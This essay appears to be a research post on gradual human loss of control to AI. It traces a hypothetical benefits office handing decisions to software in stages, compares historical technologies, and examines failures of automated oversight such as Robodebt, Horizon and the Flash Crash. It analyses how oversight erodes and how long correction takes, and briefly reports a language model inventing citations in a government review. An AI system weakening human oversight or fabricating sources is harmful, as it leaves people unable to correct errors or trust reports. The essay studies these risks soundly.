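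Other opposition to AI has little to do with extinction. Axios reports that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. In *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (Mounk, 2026), Mounk and Masley, a writer on AI, discuss why fears about the centres' water use are overblown and how to weigh the climate impact of their growing electricity demand. Jedlička would point out that even a mistaken fear can stop a data centre from being built. In November, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) argued against calling AI normal and for refusing it.

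None of this shows that people delegated less to AI. Views of a post measure attention, and a proposed law reflects what a few politicians want. A campaign that stops a data centre may make computing more expensive, but a benefits office can still use software that runs in another state. Meanwhile, millions of people were opening accounts for Meta's personal agent. Evidence that the protest had changed delegation would include, for example, offices returning decisions to their staff or users withdrawing permissions from their agents.

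### When resistance would have to come

Kulveit and colleagues reply that resistance works only while institutions need the people who resist. Strikes and tax protests would lose force as human work mattered less, though votes might stay effective for longer, as they do for pensioners, who no longer work.

A strike at the benefits office shows how quickly this power could fade.

| Stage | What stops if the caseworkers strike | What the city needs in order to turn off the software |
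|---|---|---|
| 1 | All decisions | Staff time to write letters |
| 2 | All decisions | Staff time to sort the claims |
| 3 | All decisions, unless the council lets recommendations take effect unsigned | More caseworkers, or longer waits |
| 4 | Only the sample checks | New or returning caseworkers |
| 5 | Only the sample checks | A new claims department |

The caseworkers lose most of their bargaining power between stages 3 and 4. The voters keep theirs for longer, because they can still elect a council that will end the arrangement. But by stage 5, a new council would find almost nobody who knew how to do the work.

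Suppose the office is at stage 3 and moves up a stage every three years, and that a law requiring human decisions passes five years after the first serious protests. If the protests begin now, the law passes while the office is at stage 4, and the city can still rehire people who remember the job, though doing so would be expensive. If the protests begin three years later, when the office reaches stage 4, the law passes two years after the office has reached stage 5, and the city might have to start again.

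Waiting times improve as the office loses control, so the public may see little reason to protest until stage 4 or later. To react sooner, people would have to act on what they expected to happen. Jedlička's social singularity therefore matters more for the gradual path than he suggests, because a reaction based on expectation could come while strikes still worked. But in autumn 2026 people were moved mostly by the expectation of extinction. A ban on superintelligence would leave the council free to go from stage 3 to stage 5 with software it could already buy.

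The American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which Jedlička mentions, was better timed because the writers demanded rules on how studios could use AI while the studios still needed them to write the scripts.

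## What the history of ordinary technologies shows

In the 1920s, pedestrians in American cities had many of the advantages that the screenwriters had a century later. They outnumbered drivers, usually had judges and juries on their side, and protested while the outcome was still open, but they lost. Cars, factory electricity and credit scores each changed who made certain decisions, and each change proved hard to undo. People have also reversed course, as they did with leaded petrol and, in some countries, nuclear power, though this often takes decades.

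### Drift, momentum and use

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner explains how a society can end up with arrangements that nobody chose, a process he calls *technological drift*. People adopt each new technology for narrow reasons, and the technologies then affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. Nobody is in charge of the combined result, even though every machine still has a user in charge of it. Democratic politics copes badly with this because groups organise to defend interests they can see. By the time they notice a harm, they can often only ask for compensation.

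Winner takes an example from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. Herders soon saw that with snowmobiles they could round up their reindeer in one operation, so they stopped spending the winter with the animals. The reindeer went wild, and after that only a group of snowmobiles could catch them. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females, and many families sold their stock because they could not afford the machines. A society with little inequality soon had clear winners and losers. The herders had chosen to use snowmobiles, but they had not chosen these consequences, including their dependence on the machines.

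Winner's other main idea is *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He cites American college admission tests, which students answered by marking squares for a computer to score. Students spent much of their final year practising for them, and teachers neglected writing because the tests did not measure it. Something similar could happen in the benefits office. If software makes decisions faster, the council may start to judge the office by its speed, and a caseworker who spends an hour with a family will look inefficient, even though she is still allowed to do so.

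Winner also describes stronger forms, in which an organisation influences its regulators or creates demand for what it sells. His examples include power companies that advertised electric luxuries while warning of an energy crisis. He claims that such behaviour becomes more important as systems grow, not that all large systems behave like this.

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term *technological momentum* to describe how large systems become hard to change once they exist. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that a system gains momentum when engineers have built careers on it, factories make its special parts, and banks have money tied up in its equipment. This is a weaker claim than technological determinism, because many outcomes are possible before momentum builds.

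Hughes's best evidence for those early choices comes from London. In the early twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity system with a few large power stations. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) reports that Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. British engineers were as skilled as any others, but Parliament had passed laws to protect local governments, which could not regulate or buy a company whose wires crossed their boundaries.

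London's arrangement is a useful test of the claim that competition forces everyone to adopt the most efficient system. Londoners paid high prices for electricity and used little of it, and the city's industry suffered. Despite this pressure to change, the arrangement lasted for decades because it served a political purpose. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore be right about the direction in which competition pushes institutions, but a government willing to accept the economic harm can resist for a long time.

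The historian David Edgerton thinks that most histories of technology pay too much attention to inventions and too little to what people used. He writes in *Creole technologies and global histories* that in 1924 Britain's largest railway company owned 10,000 locomotives, 10,000 horses and only about a thousand motor vehicles. Railways had increased the demand for horses, because horses moved goods to and from the station. The number of horses on American farms rose from 11 million in 1880 to more than 21 million in 1915.

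A history of AI that covered only model releases would have the same fault, since it would leave out how much of the old way of working continues alongside the models. Edgerton (1999), in *From innovation to use*, also recommends studying maintenance and repair, and Weber (2024) takes this further in *Beyond Innovation and Use, or Why We Must Follow Technologies through Time*. At the benefits office, this would mean asking who can fix the software and whether payments would continue without those people.

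### Three changes in who decides

In each of the following cases, the power to make a decision moved from one group of people to another.

| | City streets | Factory power | Consumer credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided before | Police and judges, who mostly followed customs that favoured people on foot | Factory owners, who ran their own steam engines | Loan officers and shopkeepers, who often met the applicant |
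| Who decided after | Traffic engineers and motoring groups, then highway departments | Factory managers and engineers, with power companies controlling the supply | Managers who set a minimum score, and the firms that designed the formula |
| What made return costly | Cities built for cars, with few other ways to travel | Buildings and work routines designed around electric motors | Investors who relied on scores, and the loss of experienced loan officers |

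### Cars and city streets

American owners registered about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900, 9 million in 1920 and nearly 27 million in 1930. By 2003 the figure was 231 million, according to the University of Virginia (2006). But most city families still had no car when the rules for using streets changed in favour of cars, the historian Peter Norton notes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008), so majority ownership did not cause the change.

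Before that, people used streets for walking, selling goods and children's games, and they expected drivers to adapt to these uses. In 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was 10 miles per hour, as Norton (2007) reports in *Street Rivals*. A driver who hit someone could expect little sympathy from a jury. Traffic accidents still killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

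The strongest objection came from Cincinnati in 1923, where more than 10% of residents signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that shut off its engine at 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and their allies paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters overwhelmingly rejected it. The threat persuaded the car industry it needed to change what people thought streets were for.

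Pedestrians gradually lost the freedom to cross the street wherever they liked. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, and motoring groups popularised "jaywalker" as an insult for people who crossed that way. During safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed pedestrians cards to tell them they were jaywalking. In Los Angeles, a commission dominated by car interests hired a young researcher, Miller McClintock, to draft new traffic rules, which took effect in January 1925. The police at first enforced them by whistling at offenders so that bystanders would laugh. Other cities copied the rules.

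The industry also changed the evidence about who caused accidents. Its national association gave newspapers forms for reporting accidents, collected the completed forms, and sent back its own statistics on who was to blame. George Graham, who led the effort, had received no forms when he said that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic judge was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70% to 90% of accidents. Norton found the word in 119 articles in five major newspapers from all the years up to 1922, and in 124 from 1924 alone.

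This was a loss of oversight as these debates use the term. The public could still vote on traffic rules, but some of its information about accidents now came from the industry those rules would restrict. A city that judged its benefits software by the supplier's count of errors would have the same problem.

Many people fought back. Chicago's coroner blamed speeding cars, a judge in Detroit campaigned for re-election as a defender of pedestrians, and two thirds of police chiefs in a 1926 survey still wanted compulsory speed limiters. But by 1930 most people agreed, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars. Norton writes that by then even most people who jaywalked would have accepted the word. Their idea of proper behaviour had adapted to the car, as Winner's theory would predict.

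Cities were then rebuilt for cars. For about forty years, officials treated transport as a job for highway engineers, and wider roads made other ways of travelling worse. Governments began to spend more on alternatives in the 1960s and 1970s, but by then many people had no practical choice but to drive.

The historian Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, did not see this as a defeat for the public. He argued that people there wanted cars and chose to make room for them. The vote in Cincinnati fits his account, although the industry spent heavily to win it. Both explanations could be partly true, since someone may want a car without wanting a city in which everyone needs one. Either way, the case is a poor example of pure drift, because an organised industry worked hard to get what it wanted. Researchers looking for gradual loss of control should also examine who benefits from it.

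### Factory electrification

Electricity took decades to change factories. The economist Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote partly to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920.

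The reason was mostly the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners packed the machines around the shaft, often on several floors. When they first bought electric motors, many used a large motor to turn the same shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this layout usually required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to abandon it. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design the new factories. Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s.

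The step that produced the gains also made it expensive to go back. An owner who had only replaced a steam engine with one big motor could put the engine back, but one who had removed the shaft and spread the machines across a new building would have had to rebuild. Installing the big motor resembles stage 1 at the benefits office, where software only drafts letters, and moving to the new building resembles stage 5.

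Hardly anyone campaigned to keep the overhead shaft, though workers did object to the faster pace of some modern factories. Electrification was slow mainly because rebuilding factories was expensive. This kind of delay gives people time to respond, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect with AI, but it can also mislead them. In 1899, after 17 years of electric power stations, a sceptic could have cited the 5% figure as proof that electricity did not suit factories. Two decades later, motors supplied half the power. The small share of working hours that people now spend using AI is therefore weak evidence of what the share will be in 2045.

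Electrification is better evidence about timing than about control. Factory owners came to depend on power companies, but they still decided what to make and whom to hire, and electricity was not a source of advice on those decisions.

### Credit scoring

Credit scoring is closer to the benefits office, because a formula replaced a person's judgment about other people. In the early twentieth century, an American who wanted a loan often had to persuade a loan officer that he was respectable as well as solvent. The officer might know his employer or ask his neighbours. In 1941 the statistician David Durand published a study of which facts about borrowers predicted repayment. In 1956 an engineer and a mathematician founded Fair, Isaac and Company, which turned the approach into a product that added up points for facts such as how long applicants had held their jobs.

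At first lenders had little interest in credit-scoring formulas. Then banks began to issue credit cards to millions of people, far more than loan officers could interview. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gave lenders another reason to use formulas. It banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race and other characteristics two years later. A lender could defend a tested formula more easily than an officer's impression of someone's character.

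Credit scoring went from a curiosity to standard practice in about forty years. In 1989 Fair, Isaac introduced a general score, based on a credit bureau's files, that any lender could buy. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages from lenders, recommended that lenders use such scores. A Federal Reserve survey found that by November 1996, 97% of the banks that used scoring in their credit card business used it to approve applications.

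Loan officers objected that a formula missed what an experienced person could see. Consumer advocates objected that it judged people by how much they resembled strangers, and that some of the facts it used could stand in for race. Both had a point, but the old system had served many applicants badly because officers were often prejudiced. A woman whom the bank used to refuse because she was unmarried was no worse off when the officer could no longer use his own judgment.

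Since the 1970s, American law has let loan applicants dispute errors in their credit files and ask why a lender refused them. But they can't argue with the weight the formula gives to a late payment, as they might have with a loan officer who knew they had been ill. They can also dispute only the errors they notice. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission reported that about one consumer in twenty had errors in a credit report serious enough to risk worse terms on a loan.

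A single bank would now find it difficult to return to interviews. It would need to train officers in a skill that few still have, and investors who buy loans in bundles would want scores anyway. But people still control the system. Managers choose the minimum score, and in 2023 the three main credit bureaus stopped listing medical debts under $500 after pressure from regulators. Control moved from thousands of loan officers to a much smaller number of executives, statisticians and officials. This is evidence that routine decisions can pass permanently to a rule while the rule itself remains under human control.

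### Leaded petrol and nuclear power

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Lead was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns at the wrong moment. Public health experts, including the physician Alice Hamilton, warned that it would poison people. The manufacturer suspended sales after several workers at a New Jersey refinery died in 1924, but a government committee found no good reason for a ban and sales resumed. The industry then paid for much of the research on whether leaded petrol was safe.

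The American government took 23 years to end the use of lead in petrol for road vehicles, from the first restrictions in 1973 to a ban in 1996. By then, leaded petrol had been on sale for 73 years. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Removing lead from petrol was easier than giving up cars would have been, for several reasons. Refineries could make unleaded petrol and drivers could buy it at the same filling stations, so nobody had to change how they lived. Scientists could measure lead in blood, and the average level in Americans fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The car industry also changed sides. From the mid-1970s it needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters it was fitting to meet new limits on air pollution.

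Some countries gave up nuclear power much faster. Italians voted against it in a referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany took longer. In 2002 it passed a law to end nuclear power, in 2010 it extended the life of its reactors, and in 2011 it reversed that extension after the Fukushima accident. It closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

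A nuclear plant is large, needs a licence and has a known owner, so a government can easily find and close it. Electricity from other sources uses the same wires, and most households barely notice where it comes from. But closing plants is much harder in a country that relies heavily on them. France gets around two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. A 2015 law set a target of reducing that share to 50% by 2025, but the government postponed the deadline and parliament dropped the target in 2023.

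Whether the closures were a correction is disputed, because nuclear power produces little carbon dioxide and the countries that closed plants burned more coal or gas than they otherwise would have. But the closures do show that voters can stop a large technology after it has gained momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's account with later phases in which a mature system may change its form, face opposition or shrink.

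Cuba is a less familiar example of a country returning to an older technology. Its farms had replaced most of their oxen with Soviet and east European machinery, and the number of oxen fell from 500,000 in 1960 to 163,000 in 1990. Cuba lost that support when the Soviet bloc collapsed. According to Edgerton, it then bred and trained oxen until it had 380,000 in the late 1990s, and they took the place of 40,000 tractors, which is about five extra oxen for each tractor. This took most of a decade, and would have taken longer if Cuba had kept no oxen.

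The benefits office is more like Cuba than an American filling station, because it can't go back to deciding claims by hand without experienced caseworkers. It could keep some in practice by having them decide a tenth of the claims that way. The office also has no equivalent of a blood test, and it is harder to pass a law against a harm that nobody can measure.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

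The cases support part of the argument that people could gradually lose control. Institutions can change who decides without taking away anyone's formal rights, and within a generation most people may see the new arrangement as normal. Early protest can fail, and reversal is slow when people have reorganised their lives or lost their old skills.

These cases are famous partly because they changed so much, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 10 of 100 technologies become very hard to reverse, and historians write well-known books about 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 90. Someone who read all twelve books would conclude that two thirds of technologies are hard to reverse, when the true figure is 10%. The real numbers are unknown. A fairer test would list the technologies a country used in, say, 1925 and follow all of them, including the dull ones. In *How uses, not innovations,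 drive human technology*, a review of Edgerton's work, the historian Steven Shapin reports Edgerton's view that the technologies people notice most are often not the ones that matter most.

The same caution applies to stories of resistance. Jedlička argues that people will resist AI, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. But he says that the direct effects of these attacks were often short-lived and that such comparisons are only a guide to thinking. They give little help in predicting whether resistance to AI would succeed.

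A larger difficulty is that all these technologies shifted power from some people to others. Pedestrians lost it to drivers, carmakers and engineers, and loan officers lost it to executives and statisticians. The winners still needed other people: carmakers needed workers and customers who could afford cars, and power companies needed technicians. This dependence helped keep them subject to pressure from strikes, lawsuits and elections. None of these cases tests Kulveit and colleagues' central claim, which is about what would happen once the powerful no longer needed other people.

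In 1977, Winner described the danger that a driver's aims would come to fit the car. He wrote that a crisis of control did not mean that nobody was at the wheel or that the car literally drove itself. That reassurance is less secure now that driverless cars carry passengers in several cities and AI systems write much of the code for their successors. However, the people who own and regulate these systems can still stop them, and automating a driver's job has not given machines control of transport policy.

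History gives good reason to expect that some groups will lose control to others as AI spreads, perhaps quietly and for a long time. It cannot show that humanity as a whole would lose control to AI, because no earlier technology could have operated without people. For the same reason, people's control of every technology so far is weak evidence that they will keep control of this one.

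## Cases in which institutions handed decisions to computers

When an automated system does enough harm, a government may order an inquiry that can demand internal documents and question officials under oath. These inquiries show how people stop checking a machine and why they are slow to admit that it is wrong, in much more detail than a history of cars or credit does. Four of the best-documented cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the British Post Office's Horizon software, and the Flash Crash on American stock markets. They are a biased sample because governments order such inquiries after failures, not when software works.

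| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon | Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What software did | Calculated debts from tax records | Chose which parents to investigate | Kept the accounts of post office branches | Timed the sale of $4.1 billion of futures |
| Human check on paper | Recipients could correct the figures or appeal | Officials reviewed the files, and parents could go to court | Subpostmasters could dispute a shortfall, and only a court could convict | A trader chose the settings and could cancel the order |
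| Scale | About 433,000 people and A$1.76 billion | Tens of thousands of parents | About 1,000 wrongful prosecutions | A fall of nearly 1,000 points in the Dow Jones index |
| Time before anyone in charge admitted the fault | Over 4 years | At least 7 years | About 20 years | Minutes |
| What ended it | Two court cases | Pressure from parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament | A lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters | An automatic five-second pause in trading |

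### Robodebt

In Australia, many benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Before 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income people declared with the figures their employers sent to the tax office, and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, asked the employer for details. A person took part in every investigation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017).

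Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in July 2015, raised debts against welfare recipients when the income they had reported differed from the figure their employer had reported. Unless the recipient supplied better evidence, software spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated how much the person owed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the department planned 866,857 of these reviews for three tax years. Its officers would have needed 43 years to complete that many at their previous pace.

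The fault was in the averaging. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing. The software spreads her $13,000 over the whole year, which gives $500 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 (a simpler rule than the real one), the software calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $2,600 in all. The department could then add a 10% penalty.

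The main remaining human check was the recipient, who could go online and correct the figures. But the department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to save staff time. The letters asked about income from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of those in the online system had debts based on averaging.

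Officials had plenty of warning. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In late 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, and within months newspapers were running many stories about people who had been given debts they did not owe. The Ombudsman investigated but concluded in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers then cited that conclusion when people complained. About four fifths of the reviews came after this point, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

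Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Several tribunal members ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debts of the people who had appealed and went on averaging everyone else's income. Few outsiders noticed, because the tribunal did not publish these rulings.

In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued the government in the Federal Court. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, which avoided a ruling. But the cases led it to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, who said averaging was not enough to establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November. By then it had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It refunded the money and in November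 2020 agreed to pay another A$112 million. In June 2026 Beach, a Federal Court judge, approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Some claimants may not receive their share until July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may help explain why so many people who saw the flaws did not challenge the results. That probably describes some staff. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. These officials were protecting the scheme, which is a different problem from automation bias.

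It took years to become clear that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. When the Federal Court of Australia approved the first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge saw little evidence that they had known, and remarked that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. The Royal Commission then made thousands of internal documents public, which led to the larger settlement.

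### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare benefit and also looked for fraud. NL Times (2020) reports that, from 2012, the office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the cost. It stopped their benefits without giving a reason and demanded that they repay what they had already received. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of its own contribution might have to repay all €10,000.

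From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, which makes this the case closest to modern AI. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model's output did not include reasons for the score. The tax office also treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion and singled out about 11,000 families with dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2021).

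However, the model only helped choose whom to investigate. People decided to demand full repayment, and judges upheld those demands for years. Without the model, the tax office would have applied the same harsh policy, perhaps to different families.

The Dutch tax office set one couple's repayments at €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000 and that the authorities took their two daughters into care. In all, courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the childcare benefits scandal.

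By late 2019, lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament had forced the government to admit that it had treated parents unlawfully, and the highest administrative court had abandoned its view that the law required full repayment. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020). A second committee found that the cabinet, parliament and the courts had all failed, and that the hunt for fraud had gone largely unnoticed for years (NL Times, 2024). The Netherlands had the checks expected of a democracy, but the people responsible for them shared the suspicion of claimants.

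### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash a branch should have. If the till held less, the subpostmaster who ran the branch usually had to make up the difference. But bugs in the software could make Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing.

Many subpostmasters lost their savings, and about 1,000 were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. A public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal and that at least 59 more had considered suicide, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

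A criminal trial is about the most careful human review a country offers, but English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. Subpostmasters could not see the records that might have revealed a bug. Some pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison. Many later recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem.

The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some senior people at the Post Office had known about the bugs but "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate, according to the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). As with Robodebt, excessive trust in a computer explains only part of what happened, because some people defended Horizon after they had reason not to.

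A group of 555 subpostmasters pooled their money and evidence and sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the Post Office settled, and a judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the remaining convictions. Despite the national scandal, the Post Office was still using a version of Horizon in 2025 because its attempts to replace the system had run late.

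### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, the company used a program that sold "without regard to price or time" and completed in 20 minutes a sale that would usually take five hours.

The two American regulators, the CFTC and SEC (2010), found that the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other. If such trading raised the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program would try to sell 5,400 contracts in the next minute instead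 of 1,800, even if nobody wanted to keep them.

The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and then recovered most of the loss before the market closed. The futures exchange's software had automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Some shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

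Regulators published a 151-page preliminary report within two weeks of the 2010 flash crash. They had price data for every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010). CNNMoney (2010) reported that they also introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. A market-wide circuit breaker already existed, but the index had not fallen far enough to trigger it.

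People still disagreed about the cause of the 2010 flash crash in 2015, when American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing orders he planned to cancel. Circuit breakers can halt trading whatever the cause of a crash, but they can also cause trouble. On one morning in August 2015 they stopped trading almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out what some funds were worth.

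### Why the market fault came to light so quickly

Stock exchange prices are public, so traders could see at once that something was wrong when a large company's shares sold for a cent. No public figure shows what a person's benefit debt should be. An Australian who received a false demand saw only their own letter, and could not tell whether it was a rare mistake or one of hundreds of thousands.

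The department could see all the debts, but it counted them as savings. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so the scheme looked more successful as the software produced more false debts. The Post Office likewise collected money from subpostmasters for losses that never occurred. By contrast, the errors on 6 May cost large firms money, and those firms could call the exchange within minutes.

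The false demands also went to people who found it hard to fight back. The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between recipients and the government. The law firm that brought the class action worked without a guaranteed fee, and the judge thought the case was unlikely to have been brought otherwise. A false accusation of fraud makes it even harder to fight back, because the victim's complaint is easy to dismiss as a lie.

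People therefore discover faults sooner when someone outside the institution can compare many cases. An appeals office could do this if it treated each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. Suppose a benefits office's software wrongly refuses 1,000 families for the same reason, and 50 of them appeal and win. If the office corrects only the cases that were appealed, as the Australian department did, the other 950 families still go without their benefits. If it searches for the same mistake after the first successful appeal, it can pay all 1,000.

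Recovery depended more on records and money than on technology. Australia could refund people because it had records of what it had taken from them, and the exchanges could cancel trades because they had records of those trades. Refunds could not bring back the people who killed themselves or the years that Dutch children spent away from their parents.

In these cases, oversight failed after institutions delegated decisions to computers, but the people in charge could still reverse the failures. An Australian minister could have ended Robodebt on any day of its four years. The cases show that institutions can keep harming people long after evidence of the harm is available, but not that governments gradually lose the power to stop.

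### What carries over to AI

Robodebt used fixed rules rather than AI, and those rules would stay in place until a person changed them. The government had hoped to use AI, but the national science agency's data unit warned that the data might not be good enough, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

Mistakes in fixed rules can be easier to identify and challenge than those of a language model. Lawyers could see what was wrong with averaging before the software existed, because someone had described the method to them in a few sentences. The software also made the same mistake in every case, so a few rulings could settle the cases of hundreds of thousands of people. A language model that decided claims might make a different mistake in each file, for reasons nobody could find in its code. Victims would then find it harder to show that they had anything in common, and each might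 have to prove a separate error.

AI could also prevent some of these errors. Staff could use a good model to check the student's payslips, find that she had worked for only half the year and ask her about it in plain language. But that would not have helped if the department had cared more about savings than accuracy. The pressure to cut staff and the practice of making people prove their innocence can exist with any kind of software.

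In 2025 an engineer in DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reporters obtained the code and found that the model read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It put the value of more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked over 2,000 for possible cancellation. The engineer said that people were supposed to review the list. At least two dozen of the contracts ended, though not necessarily because of the model's advice.

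In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government review of software that penalises jobseekers. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the review. The government had already published it when Chris Rudge, an outside researcher in welfare law, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a judge in Amato's Robodebt case. Rudge knew the subject well enough to recognise the mistakes.

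Neither model was deciding individual benefit claims, so these cases are only weak evidence of what would happen at the benefits office.

### The right to a human reviewer

European law already limits decisions made without human involvement. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

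European data protection authorities say that a decision is still "solely" automated if the person reviewing it lacks the authority or competence to change it, or merely signs it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But it is hard to prove that a caseworker who signs 120 recommendations a day is only a token reviewer, especially if she occasionally rejects one.

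Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such AI to choose overseers with suitable training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

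The AI Act would also probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging or Horizon's accounts, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion. Neither law limits how many cases a reviewer may handle, so a caseworker with the training, the authority and a stop button could still have only four minutes for each family.

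Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. The policies then make matters worse, because they give agencies a reason to adopt flawed software and someone to blame when it fails. Workload is part of the problem. "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule", he said in an interview quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

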